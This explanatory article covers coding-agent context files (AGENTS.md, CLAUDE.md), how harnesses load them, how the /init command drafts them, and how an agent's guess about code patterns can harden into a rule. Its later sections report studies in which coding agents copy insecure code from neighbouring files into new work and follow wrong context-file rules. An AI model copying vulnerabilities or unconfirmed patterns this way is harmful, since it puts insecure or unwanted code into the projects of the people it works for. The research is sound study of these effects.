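# Context files that coding agents write for themselves: AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and the init command

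## What context files are and how a coding session reads them

A context file is a Markdown file of instructions and descriptions that a coding agent receives when it starts work on a software project. It is commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md and usually sits at the top of the project's repository, the folder that holds the code and its version history. It covers basics such as how to build the program, how to run the tests and which conventions the team cares about. Some developers write the file by hand, while others have the agent draft it.

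A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code in a repository over many steps. The model only takes in and produces text. A program called the harness sends it text, carries out the tool calls it makes, such as opening a file or running a test, and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses.

A session is one run of an agent. Apart from what training stored in its weights, everything the model can use during a session must fit in its context window: the harness's standing instructions, the user's request, the files it has opened so far, and the output of every command. The weights do not change while the agent works, and each new session starts with an empty window. If a developer explains on Monday that database changes go into separate commits, the agent won't know this in Tuesday's session unless something adds it to the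 context again.

Anthropic describes two mechanisms that carry information from one Claude Code session to the next. "Auto memory" is a folder of notes that the model keeps for itself on one machine. A project can also commit a CLAUDE.md file to its repository, and every colleague's sessions then load it too. Anthropic advises adding a line to CLAUDE.md when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when the user retypes a correction from the last session.

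### Two file names

CLAUDE.md is older than AGENTS.md. By July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage Claude's memory* described the project's CLAUDE.md as team-shared instructions that Claude Code loads at launch. The Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* page dates the AGENTS.md project's first commit to 19 August 2025. Accounts of the origin of AGENTS.md differ slightly. The format's own site, AGENTS.md, credits a joint effort that included OpenAI Codex, Amp, Google's Jules, Cursor and Factory, while *AGENTS.md Specification*, a secondary page, credits OpenAI alone. *AGENTS.md Specification* also says the format was handed over in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which belongs to the Linux Foundation.

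AGENTS.md is ordinary Markdown with no required fields, and the vendors agreed mostly on the file's name. Claude Code did not join that agreement for over a year, and projects whose contributors used several agents often kept a CLAUDE.md that only imported or linked to AGENTS.md. With version 2.1.277 on 18 September 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Code would read AGENTS.md in any project that has no CLAUDE.md.

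The share of projects with such a file depends heavily on which projects one counts. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) is a census of 22,854 public GitHub repositories, taken in October 2026. All had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), a change within the previous 90 days and one of thirteen main programming languages. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md at the root. The share rises with popularity, reaching 59.6% among the 89 most-starred, and varies by language, from 13.0% of C projects to 40.8% of TypeScript projects. Where a repository has both files, one is usually a stub. In 1,540 of 2,388 such cases CLAUDE.md just points to AGENTS.md, and only 598 repositories keep two files with content of their own.

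*The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) found 1.4 million AGENTS.md files on GitHub in late November 2026, up from roughly 20,000 in August 2025. About half are in subfolders of larger projects, and 719,000 repositories have one at the root. Across GitHub as a whole, slightly more repositories have a root CLAUDE.md than a root AGENTS.md, but AGENTS.md is clearly more common among Zarzycki's popular projects.

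This growth is not evidence that the files help. Zarzycki describes whether they help as contested. Researchers usually study this by comparing success rates, the share of tasks in which the agent's change passes all the tests used for scoring.

### From the disk to the model's context

When a developer starts Claude Code in the folder `shop/payments`, the harness looks for CLAUDE.md in that folder and every folder above it before the model receives any request. It also looks for CLAUDE.local.md, a private companion file that the developer does not commit. According to Anthropic, the harness joins all the files it finds instead of letting one replace another. It starts with the outermost folder, so the text of `shop/CLAUDE.md` comes before that of `shop/payments/CLAUDE.md`. Files that the organisation or user has set up for all projects come earlier still. The harness adds files from folders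 below `shop/payments` only when the model reads or edits something in those folders.

Claude Code loads AGENTS.md only if this search finds neither a CLAUDE.md nor a CLAUDE.local.md in the project's path. So a developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md stops Claude Code from loading the team's file in their own sessions, unless they also change a setting.

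The harness then expands imports, so a line such as `@docs/testing.md` brings in the whole of that document. It also removes block-level HTML comments, which Anthropic recommends for notes to human maintainers because they take up no space in the context window. The model therefore doesn't see a maintainer's note about where a line came from unless it opens the file with its reading tool.

What remains goes into the context as a user message, directly after the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness supplies. Claude Code loads launch files in full but skips any file larger than 4 MiB. According to an Anthropic help page, the harness does not re-read the file at every turn. An edit made during a session normally takes effect in the next session, or after `/compact`, the command that condenses a long conversation.

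Codex works similarly, though the details differ. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, the harness builds its chain of instructions once per run. It starts with the user's global file, then goes from the project root down to the working directory, taking at most one file from each folder and joining the files with blank lines. It stops adding files when the total reaches 32 KiB, a limit the user can raise. A file named AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md in the same folder. OpenAI suggests checking the setup by starting Codex in the repository and asking it to summarise its current instructions.

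Claude Code also puts a lead-in before the text. In one version of its source code, the lead-in describes the text as codebase and user instructions that override any default behaviour and that the model must follow exactly as written. Automation Switch, a how-to site, reports a second note with the opposite emphasis, which tells the model that the content may or may not be relevant and that it should ignore anything unrelated to the task. The evidence for Codex is thinner, but a page of its repository documentation, *AGENTS.md*, refers to the message that carries the text as the "user instructions message".

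Nothing enforces the instructions that follow that capitalized lead-in. Anthropic calls the files "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that the model may not comply, especially where lines are vague or contradict each other, in which case it may pick one arbitrarily. A team that needs a guarantee has to use other parts of the harness, such as permission rules, which block actions, or hooks, which are shell commands that the harness runs at fixed points regardless of what the model does. Sharma says that in agents generally, the model weighs the file against the task, the code and the tool output, and nothing in the agent checks afterwards whether the model followed the rules.

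According to AGENTS.md, the file closest to the edited code takes precedence over other context files, and the user's chat messages override everything. OpenAI explains that the closer file takes precedence because it appears later in the combined prompt. But conflicting instructions all remain in the context window, and no program resolves the conflict beforehand, so whether the later one prevails depends on how the model treats them.

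### Descriptions and rules

Here is a short context file for an invented web shop.

| | Line in the file | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The API server is in `src/api` and the web client is in `src/web`. | Description |
| 2 | Tests run under Vitest and sit beside the files they cover. | Description |
| 3 | Run `pnpm test` before every commit. | Rule |
| 4 | Do not edit anything under `src/generated` by hand. | Rule |
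| 5 | Use named exports, not default exports. | Rule |

A description is a line about what the repository is like, and anyone can check it by looking at the repository. If the team moves the web client to another folder, line 1 becomes a stale line, one that was once true of the repository but no longer is. A rule is a line about what the agent should or should not do. It is right if it matches the team preference, which is what the people responsible for the code want, whether or not the present code shows it. Reading the code is not enough to tell whether line 5 is right, because every file in the shop might use named exports even if the team wouldn't mind a default export.

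The categories in the table overlap in practice. Line 2 describes where tests are, but an agent that has to add a test will probably take it as a hint about where to put one. AGENTS.md states that an agent will try to run the test commands a file lists, and fix any failures, before it finishes its task. A plain list of commands can therefore have much the same effect as a rule to run them.

Real files are usually much longer than five lines. The median in Zarzycki's census is 818 words per repository. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2,303 such files, contrasts a 21-line AGENTS.md in a Python bioinformatics library with a 329-line file in a project that builds agent tools. In the average repository in Zarzycki's census, 52.6% of statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions, and 17.6% are what he calls references, such as bare commands and pointers to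 other documents. These shares are approximate because a language model assigned the labels, and in a small check Zarzycki's own reading matched the model labels on description versus rule in 82 to 83% of cases. Rules probably do outnumber descriptions, though.

A developer might have written line 4 of the example after an agent edited a generated file directly and the next build overwrote the edit. Line 5 might instead have come from an init command, a built-in command (usually `/init`) that has the agent inspect the repository and write a context file. The agent would have found named exports in all of the thirty or so modules it looked through and written the pattern down as an instruction, even though the team had never discussed exports.

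The two lines differ in provenance (who or what wrote them, and on what evidence). That information would help someone decide how far to trust them, but it is lost when the file is loaded. Both lines are short imperatives in the same file, and they arrive in the same user message under the same lead-in. The version history may record who committed each line, but the harness loads only the file. A stated reason, such as "the build overwrites these files", would help, but most rules lack one. Zarzycki found no reason attached to 74.0% of directives (his term for statements with binding force), and only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence anywhere in their instructions.

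Anthropic recommends `/init` as a way to generate a first CLAUDE.md, and a third of the instruction sets in the census carry some trace of a generator, a tool, shared text or an AI-marked commit. Yet the vendors' wording encourages readers to assume that a person wrote every line. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation has a table comparing CLAUDE.md with auto memory, which lists "You" as the writer of the first and "Claude" as the writer of the second. OpenAI's *Customization* labels the repository's AGENTS.md as the one "for your team".

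A generated file is a context file whose text an agent wrote, before any human revision. A developer-committed file is the context file a project keeps in its repository, which may be human-written, generated or a mixture of the two. When a new session loads the web shop's file, lines 4 and 5 both count as the user's instructions, and nothing in the loaded text shows that a person decided line 4 and an agent guessed line 5.

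## What an init command asks the agent to write

When a developer types `/init` in Claude Code or Codex, the harness sends the model a stored prompt, and the agent handles it much as it would a typed request, using its usual tools. *Build your own /init command*, a developer's blog post, reprints Claude Code's prompt and notes that anyone can write a similar one, save it as a custom command and use it with a different agent. The file's contents therefore depend on the wording of the prompt, the files the agent happens to open, and the model.

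### One run, from prompt to commit

Suppose a developer on the invented web shop runs `/init` in Codex. The command prompts the agent to write a contributor guide named AGENTS.md. The agent lists the folders, then reads the project's commands and dependencies in `package.json`. It also reads the README, the test setup and the formatter's configuration, looks through about thirty modules and skims the recent commit messages. In a large repository, it will probably open only a small part of the code.

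According to *Build your own /init command*, Claude Code directs the agent's search tools to package files, Markdown documents and any instruction files for Cursor or GitHub Copilot, two other coding tools.

The agent then saves its draft as an uncommitted change, which the developer can edit or delete. Once the developer commits it and colleagues pull the commit, their sessions load it too. The process doesn't require anyone to read the draft first. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Init Fossilization" for a generated file that nobody reviews or updates afterwards. Five of the 14 practitioner articles reviewed in the paper describe the problem, but this count doesn't measure how often it happens.

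If the project already has a context file, Anthropic's `/init` suggests improvements instead of overwriting it, according to the company's documentation. A blogger at Rentier Digital tried the newer, interactive version on four repositories, and in the three that already had a file, the command audited the existing text. Since September 2025, Codex's welcome banner has suggested `/init` only where there is no AGENTS.md, according to the change history in *Agent IDE*, a fork of Codex.

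### The prompts compared

OpenAI publishes Codex's prompt in the tool's repository, as `prompt_for_init_command.md`. The study by dos Santos and colleagues summarises the prompt's instructions, and *AGENTS.md Contributor Guide*, a third-party adaptation, apparently reuses much of the wording. The source for Claude Code's default prompt is text that users reverse-engineered. The table compares these with Claude Code's interactive prompt and with the prompt for opencode, another coding agent, which *opencode init prompt* (2026) reprints.

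| Item | Codex | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, interactive | opencode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Build, test and development | Build, lint and test, including how to run a single test | Only those the model couldn't guess | Build, lint and test, especially a single test |
| Structure | Folders and modules | Architecture that takes several files to understand | Non-obvious decisions, no component lists | No request |
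| Code style | Indentation, style preferences, naming, formatting tools | No request | Only where it differs from the language's defaults | Imports, formatting, types, naming, error handling |
| Commits and pull requests | Commit conventions from the Git history, pull request requirements | No request | Branch, commit and pull request conventions | No request |
| Existing instructions | No request | Important parts of the README and of Cursor and Copilot rules | Important parts of other tools' instruction files | Cursor and Copilot rules |
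| Length | 200–400 words | No figure | No figure, but each line must prevent a mistake | About 150 lines |

opencode's wording is close to that of an older prompt. *init Command* preserves source code from March 2025, apparently Claude Code's, in which the prompt makes two main requests: commands, and "code style guidelines" on matters such as imports and naming. opencode was still making both in January 2026. Crush, a further agent, makes them too but wants 20 to 30 lines where opencode wants 150.

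The later default version of Claude Code's init prompt no longer asks for code style. It asks for the "big picture" and tells the model to leave out generic advice, such as a reminder to write unit tests, and lists of files that the agent could easily find. It also tells the model not to add sections such as "Tips for Development" unless a file it has read contains that material.

Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, both have prompts that explicitly call for an overview section, according to *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a 2026 study by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai.

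The main change in 2026 was an interactive version of Claude Code's `/init`, which Rentier Digital says was announced in March. As Anthropic describes it, the command first asks the user what to set up: CLAUDE.md files, hooks, or skills (instructions that load only when a task needs them). A subagent, a helper run with its own context, then explores the code. The command asks follow-up questions and shows a proposal before it writes any files. Users still have to turn this version on by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_NEW_INIT` to 1, so most people who type `/init` presumably get the older behaviour. The 22 June 2026 version of Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, a collection that the company extracts from the released program, still has a separate prompt for creating CLAUDE.md.

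Codex's prompt seems to have changed little by comparison. As of the end of January 2026, the last change to the file was a renaming in August 2025. *AGENTS.md Beyond /init* (2026), a blog post from June, criticizes the resulting draft for covering code style and commit guidelines but leaving out security constraints and newer features such as hooks and skills. The post acknowledges that the draft may be enough for one developer starting a new project.

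### What the agent can find out from the code

Some of the requested items have a definite answer in the repository. The package file lists the dependencies, and the directory tree shows the folder structure. The Agentic AI Foundation says an agent can often work out the language, common naming patterns and test locations without help.

An agent can copy a command correctly and still give bad advice. The Agentic AI Foundation mentions an obvious build command that produces an incomplete binary. A small change may also need a specific validation command that can't be inferred from the test suite. Running the commands would catch some of these errors, but none of the four prompts in the table includes an instruction to run the build and test commands before listing them.

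Other information is mostly missing from the code. In another of the Foundation's examples, two packages may look as though they can depend on each other, but the project's architecture forbids it. The code shows which database the web shop uses, but not whether the team compared alternatives, inherited the database from an earlier product, or regrets it. The agent can find the reason only if somebody wrote it down in a design document or a commit message and the agent opens the right one.

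Unfinished work can mislead an agent about a team's conventions. Say the web shop's team is replacing an old date library, still used in forty files, with a new one, so far used in five. An agent that goes by frequency will conclude that the old library is the convention, although new code should use the new one.

It is also hard for the agent to tell what reviewers reject, because the main branch of a repository contains the changes the team accepted. Rejected changes, and the comments explaining the rejections, usually stay on a site such as GitHub and aren't in the developer's local copy of the code. Codex's prompt nevertheless asks for pull request requirements. A contributor guide or a pull request template may supply them, but without either, the agent has to infer them from accepted changes.

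### Asking for conventions

The word "convention" can mean a pattern in the code or a rule the developers agreed on. The web shop's named exports are certainly a pattern, but the developers may not have agreed on them as a rule. A prompt to list conventions doesn't distinguish between the two meanings.

Codex's prompt, at least in the wording that *AGENTS.md Contributor Guide* reuses, asks the agent to summarise the commit message conventions "found in the project's Git history". It also asks the agent to *specify* indentation rules, "language-specific style preferences" and naming patterns, but gives no source for them. The agent has to infer people's preferences mostly from code, and the prompt doesn't ask it to say when it is guessing.

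The prompt's demands on length and tone add to the problem. The document should be concise, with "actionable" explanations and an "instructional" tone. An accurate note on the web shop would be "All thirty modules examined use named exports; no document mentions a rule." In a guide of 200 to 400 words, this is easily shortened to "Use named exports", and the reader can't tell that the instruction is based only on a pattern in the code.

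Some conventions have stronger evidence behind them. If the shop's formatter enforces two-space indentation, somebody configured it that way or at least adopted its defaults. A line about indentation is then probably right, but it is redundant because the formatter will fix the spacing anyway. Dos Santos and colleagues call such lines "Lint Leakage" and found them in the context files of 62 of 100 popular projects. They sampled whatever files the projects had committed, generated or not, so init commands may account for only some of those cases, although telling an agent to include indentation rules does make such lines more likely.

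With Claude Code's default prompt, the agent makes fewer guesses about style. It takes preferences mainly from existing text, by carrying over the important parts of the README and of other tools' rules. That text is a better source than a count of exports if a person wrote it and it is still current. The agent can still infer conventions from the code, since Anthropic says the command's output includes the "project conventions it discovers", which can be read to include patterns in the code.

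The interactive version deals with the problem most directly. Its prompt tells the model to note what it could not work out from the code and ask the user about it. The model may not mark any answer as recommended, because the aim is to learn how this team works, regardless of best practice. But the model should ask only what the code can't answer, so if it believes the code already answers the question about named exports, it has no reason to ask. The user would then have to notice the line in the proposal or the finished file.

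### What a fresh draft contains

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the recommended init commands of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on Python repositories, using two different models with Codex. When they read the resulting files, they found that most contained an overview of how the code is organised, instructions on tooling and setting up the environment, and instructions for running the tests.

They also had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judge whether each generated file contained an overview of the codebase.

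| Agent and model | Request in the prompt | Files with an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | High-level overview only, no listing of what is easily discovered | 100% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Overview section | 99% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | Overview section | 95% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | Overview section | 36% |

Sonnet 4.5 may have followed Claude Code's prompt even though 100% of its files were counted as having an overview. The prompt asks for high-level architecture, and a file that gives only that could still count. The figure doesn't show how many files also contain the folder-by-folder listing that the prompt warns against.

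The two Codex rows are more informative, because both models worked from the same prompt and one included an overview almost three times as often as the other. So a developer can't predict the draft from the prompt alone. (In the same study, neither the overviews nor the choice of prompt brought a consistent gain in results.)

Eight of the 12 developer-committed files in the study also had a dedicated overview, and four of those went through the directories one by one. The developers' files otherwise had no clear set of topics in common and tended to be shorter than the generated ones.

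### Reasons to run the command, and the alternatives

OpenAI presents AGENTS.md as the next step once a developer has found a way of prompting that works. Instead of repeating the same instructions, the developer puts them in a file that loads automatically. This is mostly an argument for having a file. `/init` makes it faster to start one, since the developer gets a draft to edit instead of an empty page.

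OpenAI also lists six things a good file covers. Codex's init prompt has no section for two of them, the "do-not" rules and the definition of when a task is done. These two are also the least likely to be evident from the code.

Anthropic likewise calls the generated file a starting point and advises users to refine it with instructions that Claude "wouldn't discover on its own". This implies that the draft consists largely of things Claude would discover. The file would then save time, because one session reads several files to work out the architecture and later sessions can skip some of that reading. The default prompt gives the same reason, that future instances should become productive more quickly. *Build your own /init command* also claims better results with the file than without one, but offers no measurements. Gloaguen and colleagues measured success rates and advise leaving generated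 files out for now.

A developer who wants a context file quickly but distrusts the agent's guesses can use the interactive version. It takes longer, and how good the file is depends on who answers the agent's questions. Someone who has just joined the team and runs `/init` to learn the code can't tell the agent what reviewers reject.

The usual alternative is to write the file by hand. Code with Andrea's *Should You Use /init to Generate CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md?* recommends a minimal hand-written file in many cases and treats `/init` mainly as a way to explore a project, with the developer keeping only the useful parts of the output. *Agentic Coding*, a policy from the cloud software project OpenStack, goes further by limiting AGENTS.md to pointers to other documents and a few guardrails. It states that the file is "not a contributor guide", whereas Codex's prompt requests one. Project rules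 go into documentation that people also read, or into automated checks where possible.

The last option is to have no context file. The agent then starts every session from the README, the configuration and the code, and it isn't given an earlier agent's guesses as instructions. If those sources leave something out, such as the half-finished move to a new date library, the developer has to repeat it in each session or write it down somewhere the agent will look.

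## How a guess about the code becomes a standing rule

The clearest example of an agent's guess becoming a rule is a half-finished change, like the web shop's move to a new date library. Suppose a repository has 40 modules that make HTTP requests. Thirty use an old HTTP library and ten use its replacement, because the team decided some months ago to switch and is converting the modules gradually. Nobody recorded the decision in the repository. A developer now runs the init command, and the agent opens eight of the 40 modules.

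### From eight files to a rule and back

If the agent picks the eight modules at random, there is about a 91% chance that at least five use the old library. The chance of a tie is about 7%, and the chance of a majority for the new library is below 2%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real agents choose files by name and by following imports. Reading more files wouldn't help. An agent that read all forty would find 30 using the old library and 10 using the new one, and if it went by the majority it would be wrong every time. The current text of the files doesn't show the order in which they changed. An agent could find that in the version history, where every recent change of library went in the same direction.

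The agent then turns what it saw in eight modules into a statement about all forty, leaving out the exceptions. It will usually have seen some, since about 92% of random samples of eight contain at least one module with the new library. If the draft had included the words "six of the eight modules read", anyone who knew about the move would have recognised the exceptions. When the agent generalises, it also settles on one explanation of the pattern, although the code doesn't record the reason, just as it didn't for the web shop's database.

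The agent then rewords the description "Most HTTP modules use the old library" as the rule "Use the old library for HTTP requests". Once the team finishes moving off the old library, a simple search would show that the description is out of date, but the rule will look like one that people have been breaking. The agent could have kept the description, though it would give later sessions less direction.

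By this point the evidence and the doubt are lost too, because the names of the eight modules and the exceptions among them were only in that session's context window. A note in the file such as "inferred from 8 of 40 modules, not confirmed" would have recorded the rule's basis and the doubt about it. Context files rarely contain such notes, judging by Zarzycki's 2026 census, in which 74.0% of directives give no reason. The most common form there is a plain imperative that doesn't mark how binding it is. Projects can give reasons when they want to, since 82.9% of instruction sets contain at least one. The 74.0% covers both hand-written and generated text, so it doesn't measure how often init commands leave reasons out.

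Then somebody commits the file. The version history attaches that person's name to every line, including lines they never read, so a guess by the agent becomes hard to tell from a colleague's decision. The committer could preserve the difference by recording in the commit message which command produced the draft and which lines somebody confirmed. People seem to rarely discuss these files at this stage. Dos Santos and colleagues collected 383 pull requests that touched the context files of 100 popular projects, and found substantive discussion of the file in only 17. Some reviewers will have read the file carefully without commenting.

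In later sessions, the agent receives the line as part of the user's instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents follow such instructions well, and they often do so even when a line is wrong. An agent adding a forty-first module therefore writes it with the old library. The finished module looks the same as one written by someone who preferred that library, so the agent would have to name the rule in its commit message to record the real reason.

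The next init run will read the new module along with the rest. Suppose agents add ten modules this way and nobody converts any. The old library's share rises from 75% to 80%, and a new random sample of eight modules will include at least five that use it about 96% of the time, even though the team hasn't expressed any view in the meantime. The drafting agent can avoid counting the modules that agents wrote under the rule as support for it only if the history marks them.

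If an agent in Cursor or Copilot wrote a guess into that tool's rules, Claude Code's init command can also carry it into CLAUDE.md as an existing instruction. Someone who later finds the same line in both files may think the second confirms the first.

### What a pattern is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far thirty matching files should change someone's mind. Start with the odds that the team wants a pattern: the probability that it does, divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each observation has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the team wants the pattern, divided by the probability of seeing it if the team doesn't. For independent observations, the ratios multiply:

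posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

"Independent" here means that, once we fix what the team wants, one file tells us nothing further about the next.

In the web shop example, developers might use named exports 90% of the time on a team that wants them and 30% of the time on a team that doesn't care. Each independent human choice of a named export then multiplies the odds that the team wants them by 3, so three such choices, each in a different file, multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If the odds started at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, they end at 27 to 4, or 87%.

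Now suppose an agent wrote thirty files and would have used named exports whatever the team wanted. The pattern is equally probable under both hypotheses, so each file gives a ratio of 1, the thirty ratios multiply to 1, and the probability stays at 20%. The ratios would also be 1 if the agent had tossed a coin to choose the export style for each file, because the coin doesn't depend on what the team wanted either.

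Copied code is harder to judge by intuition. Suppose a developer makes one real choice and 29 later files imitate it. The weight of the second file as evidence depends on how probable the pattern was given that the first file already had it. An imitator was nearly certain to repeat the pattern under both hypotheses, so the first file contributes a factor of 3 and each of the others about 1.

| Evidence, starting from a probability of 20% | Ratio per file | Combined ratio | Probability that the team wants the pattern |
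|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent human choices | 3 | 27 | 87% |
| Thirty files by an agent that would have produced the pattern anyway | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| One human choice and 29 exact imitations | 3, then 1 | 3 | 43% |
| Thirty files by authors who copy an existing example 90% of the time and otherwise choose for themselves | 1.06 | 6.5 | 62% |
| Thirty copies mistaken for independent choices | 3 | about 200 trillion | almost 100% |

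For authors who mostly copy, the ratio per file is (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3), or 0.99 ÷ 0.93, which is about 1.06. Thirty of their files provide less evidence than two independent choices. An agent that writes a confident rule because thirty files agree is counting copied choices as independent evidence.

The same arithmetic applies to the HTTP example, where people may well have written all forty modules. A module from before the team's decision would use the old library whether or not the team wants it today, so its ratio is close to 1. The ten converted modules outweigh the other thirty as evidence of what the team wants now, because hardly anyone would do the work of converting a module if the team meant to keep the old library.

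People chose to merge the agent's thirty files, but this is weak evidence that the team wants named exports, because a reviewer who doesn't care about exports would also accept the files. The merge is some evidence that the team doesn't dislike the pattern, at least if the reviewers read closely. Agent-written code can also reflect the team's preference if somebody told the agent what it was, but then the instruction is the evidence, and the thirty files add almost nothing to it.

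### Reading preferences from the state of the world

Researchers have studied how robots can infer what people want from the way they left things. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that a robot usually arrives in a place where people have been acting, and that its state is therefore "already optimized for what humans want". In the paper's main example, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been moving around the room. Relatively few routes would have spared it, so she must have cared about it, and the robot should go round it too.

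Their algorithm considers possible sets of preferences, written θ. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the observed state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ), summed over all possible pasts

It then picks the θ under which the observed state is most probable. In small grid worlds, the robot avoided the vase. It inferred from a basket with two apples that it should harvest apples, though nobody had given it that task. It attached no value to the position of a toy train, because the train runs along its track by itself and Alice's preferences don't help explain where it is.

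The treatment of the train assumes that the robot knows what happens in its environment on its own and what each action leads to. Shah and colleagues themselves call this assumption unrealistic. Without that knowledge, they say, it is hard to tell whether humans produced a given feature of the state. They also assume that a human with preferences acted in the environment before the robot came.

That last assumption fails when an agent produced the state. If the agent wrote the web shop's modules out of habit, or by imitating other files, then p(s₀ | θ) is the same for every θ the team might have, and the code is no evidence for one over another. The agent is like the toy train in this respect. An observer could allow for this by treating the agent as part of the dynamics, but would first have to know which files it wrote.

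Some of the difficulties in the 2019 paper arise even when humans did all the work. In one room, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. When the robot knew where she had started, it learned nothing from the intact vase and walked through it. Similarly, a team that has never had to choose between export styles leaves little evidence of which one it prefers. Shah and colleagues also suspect that an algorithm that sees only part of a long plan may infer bad preferences. A coding agent is in that position when it reads a codebase in which ten of forty modules have been converted.

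*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) developed the idea further by interpreting the state as a choice that people made implicitly, such as when a pristine carpet shows that everyone must have walked around it. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced hand-coded features with learned ones, and cautions that information from the state can't completely replace supervision. The 2019 paper ends by suggesting that perhaps the robot should use the inferred preferences to tell Alice about conflicts and ask her, which would suit init commands too. Claude Code's interactive `/init` does ask the user questions, but only about what the model treats as unanswered by the code.

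### How readily agents copy what is there

Whether agent-written code has a ratio near 1 depends on how agents choose. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex. The agents added an endpoint, an address at which a program answers requests, to a small task-manager application built for the study. In each of six cases, two ways of writing the endpoint worked equally well. For example, the agent could return a task's ID as a number or as text.

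When the application had no endpoints to imitate, 359 of 360 runs made the same choice as the other runs of that case, regardless of the agent. When the researchers added six endpoints that all did it the other way, 359 of 360 runs followed those. The application had no team behind it and no preference to discover, yet the code was almost perfectly uniform in both conditions. However, in the runs with existing endpoints, the task text asked the agents to follow the code's conventions, as many contribution guides do, so agents may copy less without that instruction. Each of the six defaults was also the most direct way to do the job, and agents may agree less on other choices.

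The evidence on libraries is older. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), Twist, Harman and colleagues had eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, write the first code for several projects. Every response for a web scraper used Requests, a well-established HTTP library for Python. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask and 9% used the newer FastAPI. If a project began with code like this, its HTTP library may reflect only the model's habit. However, these models weren't working in a repository, and Twist and colleagues mention early signs that agents in real repositories choose more varied libraries.

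Agents' choices also depend on where the examples are, not just on which pattern is most common. In the task-manager application, Zhu and colleagues varied how many of the three task endpoints used the designated alternative. When one endpoint file used it, 21% of runs adopted it, rising to 49% with two files and 96% with three. When the three matching files were in a neighbouring part of the application, only 4% of runs adopted it. In one setting, a single example in the right file influenced agents more than two examples elsewhere.

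In a folder of the HTTP repository that the team has already converted, an agent with no context file would probably copy the new library from the files around it, but a generated rule can override that. Zhu and colleagues also put a rule into CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that contradicted all six existing endpoints, and the agents followed it in 60 of 60 runs. Agents may follow an ordinary line from an init draft less reliably, because the rule in the study stated that it took precedence over existing code, which init drafts seldom do. Still, a rule guessed from the unconverted part of the repository could lead an agent to use the old library in the converted part.

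Agents also copy insecure code, which surely nobody on a project wants. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the repository. In 96 tasks that called for a new web backend, insecure neighbouring applications reduced the share of correct and secure results by an average of only 3.4% compared with having no neighbours. The effect was much larger in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, where the agents had to fill in a missing piece of code and the gap between secure and insecure surroundings averaged 35.4%. Telling the agents to follow the existing style made them copy more, so a generated line such as "follow the existing code style" can do harm. Security warnings reduced the copying but didn't end it.

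Sun and colleagues then asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had written, and the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Asked to explain the code, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the codebase. A model's account of its own choice is weak evidence about the cause, but the comparison between secure and insecure surrounding code doesn't depend on it. The 69.9% detection rate suggests that an agent could often recognise a doubtful pattern while drafting a context file if the init prompt asked it to look for one.

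Some evidence suggests that agents reuse too little existing code. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed agents over several rounds of work on the same repository, with the code from each round carried into the next. They read 83.6% of the relevant code in the first round and only 35.4% in the fifth. Giving them the full source of their earlier work hardly increased reuse. But an agent can easily imitate the style of an existing function without calling it. It then writes another helper for HTTP requests in the same style as the last, and the next time an agent drafts the context file, it has one more matching file to count.

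None of these experiments follows a repository through successive drafts of its context file. There is evidence for the separate steps, but the full loop is inferred from them, and how quickly it would run in a real project is unknown.

### When the existing pattern is a good guide

Existing code is still often the best evidence available. Many projects have no written conventions, and a person new to the team would also open a few neighbouring files and follow their example. The HTTP repository is a deliberately hard case. If the team had never decided to move, the same eight files would have led the agent to the right rule. When people wrote the code under a preference they still hold, a handful of independent examples is enough to identify it, as the ratio of 27 shows.

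Agents also copy good practice. Sun and colleagues found that agents wrote more secure new code when the neighbouring applications were secure than when there were none.

Consistency is useful even when nobody chose the pattern. A program with one HTTP library has one set of timeouts to configure, one kind of error to catch and one dependency to keep up to date. If all thirty of the web shop's modules use named exports, a default export in the thirty-first will briefly confuse somebody. A rule to follow the surrounding code can therefore be sensible even when it would be false to say that the team prefers the pattern.

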